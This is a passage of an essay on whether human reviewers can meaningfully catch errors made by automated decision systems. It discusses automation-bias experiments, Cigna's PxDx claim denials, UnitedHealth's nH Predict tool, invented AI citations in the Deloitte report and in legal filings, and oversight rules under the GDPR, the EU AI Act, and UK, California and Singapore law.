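| Treatment and AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
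|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and thought the treatment worked better for those patients. They also gave the useless treatment almost the same ratings as the effective one.

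In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. Given how often they treated each group, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The gap arose only because more of the first group got an effective treatment. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and 70% of them recovered in both.

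This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. The doctors may have remembered mainly the patients who recovered after treatment, and the "highly sensitive" group had about twice as many of them. Some doctors may also have misunderstood the question and reported the share of treated patients who recovered instead of how much the treatment added. That share was 70%, close to the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6. But this misunderstanding wouldn't explain why they rated the treatment lower for the other group.

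The task was artificial. The doctors had no patient histories and didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. No group of doctors got the same labels from a person, so the experiments don't show that people are more reluctant to doubt an AI than another person.

The doctors had one advantage over a company, because they learned each outcome immediately. But they saw the outcomes one at a time and had to remember them. A company's analyst could put all 60 patients in a table and see within minutes that the labels were useless. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on staff to notice a system's errors through experience than against formally analyzing its results.

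Even a good analyst needs data that the system's own decisions haven't distorted. Suppose the lender's system labels some borrowers as high-risk and charges them more interest. The higher payments could cause extra defaults, which would make the label look accurate. The lender could test this by charging a random tenth of these borrowers the ordinary rate. If they defaulted no more often than borrowers without the label, the system would have been wrong about them, even if its predictions had matched earlier results.

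## Responsibility without power to correct, and what the law asks of a reviewer

The fifth premise of the argument for strategic oversight is that people who set a system's goals and limits can answer for what it does. Answering for a decision means explaining it to the people it affects, putting it right if it was wrong, and accepting blame for it. Companies often give that responsibility to whoever signs off on each case, even if that person has little chance of correcting the machine. Moving it to the people who set the goals and limits helps only if they have more power to correct errors than the person who signed off.

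To correct an error, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, information that could reveal the error, the competence to recognise it and the authority to change the decision. Review is meaningful if the reviewer has all four, and nominal otherwise. Meaningful review can still miss errors, as the Greek teachers did when they left harsh marks partly uncorrected. If the review was nominal, it's hard to justify blaming the reviewer for an error that only a meaningful review could have caught.

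A person can have all four for one kind of error but not for another. The invented lender's reviewer can correct a misread income with a payslip and five minutes, but can't correct an unfair rule that someone else controls.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna handled claims for certain cheap tests and treatments. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. Claims that didn't match went to Cigna's doctors. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 of them in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

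That comes to 100 hours. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. The doctors were competent, but on this account they had neither the time nor the information to find an error. The extent of their authority is less clear. They could presumably have refused to sign, but Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

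Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) also said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* from Becker's, the company said that PxDx covers about 50 services and automatically pays correctly coded claims. It said the other claims go to a physician, at most 50 at a time, for individual review.

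Whether PxDx counts as AI does not affect whether a doctor examined the claim. Cigna's point about costs to patients matters more, although the company acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs" in a 2014 presentation. ProPublica reports that Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, so it is still unclear how an individual review could take about a second.

The same presentation suggests why nobody opened the files. Cigna was considering whether to add a nerve test to the list. It had previously paid claims for the test without looking at the files, and it expected that adding the test would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so meaningful review would have cost more than it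 saved. PxDx made the denials affordable by letting Cigna issue them without opening the files.

None of this shows that most of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said its purpose was to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. If the list was accurate, most denials may have followed the patients' plans, but the doctors' signatures are not evidence either way.

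Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the central question as whether an algorithm could provide the individual review that California insurance law requires. In March 2025, a federal judge let some claims proceed, and Courthouse News reports that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. In its reply to the court, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied breaking the law. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a larger group. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

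### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict tool

A similar case against UnitedHealth depends more on the reviewers' authority. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, including families of patients who have died, allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice and disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. If that is true, the reviewers might have been unable to correct the tool even with plenty of time and information. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

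The plaintiffs also allege that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure covers only appealed denials, but many people have repeated it as the tool's error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be about 200 appeals and over 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. If every patient with a good case appealed, the error rate would be about 0.2%. If the appealed denials were typical of all denials, it would be over 90%.

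According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims but allowed those about breaches of the insurance documents. The surviving claims concern a promise in the plan materials, which told patients that clinicians would make coverage decisions, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, these include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

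In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. As with Cigna, there is no finding on the facts.

In both cases, the companies are in court partly because they had told people that a clinician would decide. The plaintiffs can argue that the companies broke this promise without showing that a clinician would have caught more errors. An insurer could avoid the argument by promising less, but that would not make its decisions more accurate.

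### Signatories who could have checked

Sometimes the person who signs has everything needed to find the error. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report, which reviewed an automated system that penalises jobseekers, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed the problem after the government published the report. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

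Looking up 141 references at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours. Deloitte's staff had the time, the references, the expertise and control over the text, so the job was feasible. The department had the same chance to check before it published.

Lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without reading the decisions. Both stood by the decisions after the court raised doubts. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two, including the practice group's leader, had their names on the filings.

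American lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made reasonable inquiries. The penalties for invented citations are fair because looking up a citation is quick. But they don't seem to have deterred lawyers much, as courts have found invented citations in hundreds of filings since 2023.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. This protects the system's makers and the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

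One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though the control room's design had deprived them of the information they needed.

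Responsibility is harder to judge in a later case. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver had some power to prevent the crash and was at fault. But Uber was also at fault for how it had set up its test drives. It had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one and had done little to counter the loss of attention that long monitoring causes.

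Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. In some failures, the front-line staff escape most of the blame. Knight Capital itself paid the penalty for its trading fault, and Zillow's investors sued the company and its executives rather than the staff who bought the houses.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green extended the criticism to laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green concludes that the policies are worse than having no such rule, because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that a person has the final say. If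 the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to stop it.

The first step fits most of the evidence on reviewers but is too strong as a general claim. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial, for example, found more cancers with AI without raising more false alarms. The second step is harder to show because it is about what agencies would do without the rule. Some would drop a doubtful system that they could no longer describe as supervised. Others might run it with nobody for people to complain to.

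Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review and reject the justification. A private lender has no equivalent of this public review, but it could apply the rest of the proposal by refusing to count human review as a safeguard until a test with seeded errors shows that the reviewers catch at least some of them.

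### Appeals, respect and the power to stop

Someone who accepts that people catch few errors in routine review can still want them to handle appeals, because an appeal gives the reviewer new information and a reason to look. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed to the company, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

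But very few people appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that 10% of denials are wrong and that patients with a wrongful denial are four times as likely to appeal as the others. Only about 15% of wrongly denied patients would appeal, so even perfect appeal reviewers would leave about 85% of the errors in place. Reviewing appeals still costs much less than reviewing everything. If 5% of the lender's 4,000 refused applicants appealed each month, spending half an hour on each appeal would cost about $4,000, roughly an eighth of the cost of full review.

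People may also want a hearing even if it doesn't change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students carry out a task under goals set by an experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. This supports giving refused applicants someone to talk to. It also means a company can make a process seem fairer with a hearing that changes nothing, which is close to what Green fears.

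Finally, people can stop a system, and they don't need to catch most errors to know when they should. Suppose the lender's reviewers catch only 10% of errors. With 500 errors a month, they make 50 corrections, or two or three each working day. If a faulty update raises errors to 2,000 a month, reviewers catching the same share make nine or ten corrections a day. Anyone counting the corrections would see the change within days. The reviewers would also need permission to halt the system, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

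Pan writes in The Business Times that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there, but the bank should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. A lender that keeps staff for appeals and emergencies shouldn't tell its regulator that they catch bad loans.

### European law

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), software alone may make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires the human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the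 authority and competence to change the decision.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

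The ruling applies to nominal review, but it could also apply to good review of an accurate system, because alert reviewers would agree with such a system nearly every time. The lender would need records of what its reviewers examined and what they changed to show that it doesn't draw strongly on the system. Article 22 itself doesn't set a required level of accuracy for the person who intervenes.

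The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring that people catch errors. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this as apparently the first mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't list time separately, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of support.

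*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points out that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer controls their workload and how strictly they are held accountable. The provider might just add a warning, which is probably the weakest remedy. The provider might also encourage overseers to doubt the system, since the deployer would bear the consequences of the extra wrongful overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" requires more than a warning, and that deployers share the duty where they control the causes.

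Proving a breach would be difficult. One missed error doesn't show that the overseer was biased, and many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with the overseer's. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps. Time stamps would reveal a review that took 1.2 seconds, but not that a reviewer who spends five minutes on each file catches no errors.

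These duties don't yet apply. According to National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, and the delay covers both providers and deployers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The EU wants to use the time to finish technical standards, and Laux and Ruschemeier have proposed that such standards refer to current research on automation bias.

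### Britain, California and Singapore

British law now makes it easier to leave people out of decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Companies may make most such decisions without a special justification, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. In the ICO's example of a manager who only glances at red-rated candidates, the company would therefore have to offer these safeguards, but the law wouldn't require anyone to look at the candidates more carefully before deciding.

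California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. From 1 January 2027, its rules will cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the company must generally notify people, explain its use of the technology, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person. The rules exempt much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law, so most of them might not apply to the invented lender.

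California has gone further for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own records and circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tool[s]", so an insurer can't avoid it by saying that its system isn't AI. It doesn't cover many plans that employers fund themselves, which fall mainly under federal law. The law would forbid a denial that nobody had examined, but an insurer could comply even if its doctors examined every file and missed most of the errors.

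Singapore's guidance puts the duty on the institution as a whole. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published guidelines for all financial institutions. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that boards and senior managers should set how much risk the institution will accept and oversee that risk, with clear lines of accountability. Human oversight is one of several controls, along with testing and monitoring, that should be proportionate to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that credit decisions need stricter controls and that each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems with the names of the people accountable for them.

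Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that, under the November 2025 draft, oversight should allow for reviewers' automation bias and decision fatigue. MAS guidelines aren't law, so a breach is not an offence in itself, but the regulator can take it into account when it assesses a bank. MAS expects banks to have governance in place by October 2027 and the detailed controls a year later. It plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents.

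| Rule | Start | Must a person take part? | Must reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Often, at least on request | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 for credit and hiring | Yes, with competence, training, authority and support | Oversight must be effective, but there is no required catch rate |
| UK rules on automated decisions | February 2026 | Usually only on request | No |
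| California privacy rules | January 2027 | No, but real involvement exempts the company | No |
| California health insurance law | January 2025 | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | No |
| Singapore's guidelines for banks | October 2027 and 2028 | Where the risk calls for it | Banks should test and review their controls, but there is no required catch rate |

Most of these rules distinguish a meaningful review from a nominal one, which improves on requiring only a signature, but few address whether the review works. The recruiters and bankers who passed on an AI's bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were competent, free to disagree and forewarned, so they would have met much of what these laws require of a reviewer. Green's criticism therefore still applies to the newer rules, though less strongly to the AI Act and Singapore's guidelines, under which a regulator could ask for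 evidence that the oversight works.

### Reviewer, process owner or board

A company can owe someone compensation even when there is no reviewer to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling settled the customer's claim, but the company still has to decide who inside it must explain the error and prevent the next one.

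Most of the executives interviewed in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* work for software vendors, and they would give that job to a named owner of each process. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware says, "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On this view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee answers only for decisions they can actually make. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says a system without a named owner shouldn't be running, and ITPro concludes that the owner must be able to change or suspend the system.

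This is a sensible rule, and under it different people at the lender are responsible for different errors. A reviewer who had the payslip and five minutes to check it should answer for approving a misread income. If the misreadings come from a fault that recurs in hundreds of files, the process owner should answer for not having looked for it. The owner should also answer for an unfair rule, since only someone with results for whole groups of applicants can see that it is unfair. The board, or the credit committee acting for it, should answer for the default rate it chose to accept and for hiring five reviewers when the work needed ten.

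Regulators have already held individual managers responsible in this way. In 2023, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly. It didn't accuse him of making the technical errors. The case didn't involve AI, but the same standard would suit the owner of an automated lending process, because it depends on what the person could have done from that position.

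Responsibility at the top can also be nominal. Suppose the lender's credit committee meets for three hours a quarter and the system makes 30,000 decisions a quarter. The committee then has 0.36 seconds per decision, less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent. This comparison would be unfair if the committee claimed only to have set the limits and judged the results, but fair if the lender told refused applicants that the committee stood behind each decision.

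Even to oversee limits and results, the committee needs the same four things as a reviewer. If its papers contain only the default rate, it can't notice 500 wrongful refusals a month. If none of its members can tell a sound loan from a bad one, it can't judge a sample of files. If it needs the consent of a sales director whose bonus depends on loan volume to suspend the system, it lacks authority. Members who accept the title of overseer under those conditions put themselves in the moral crumple zone in place of the reviewers.

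A committee, unlike a loan reviewer, can usually order a sample of refused applicants, hire more staff or change the rules on who may stop the system. So it can't excuse itself by saying it never saw the errors. If its members turned down a $20,000 test that would have shown the system was refusing creditworthy people, they should answer for the refusals.
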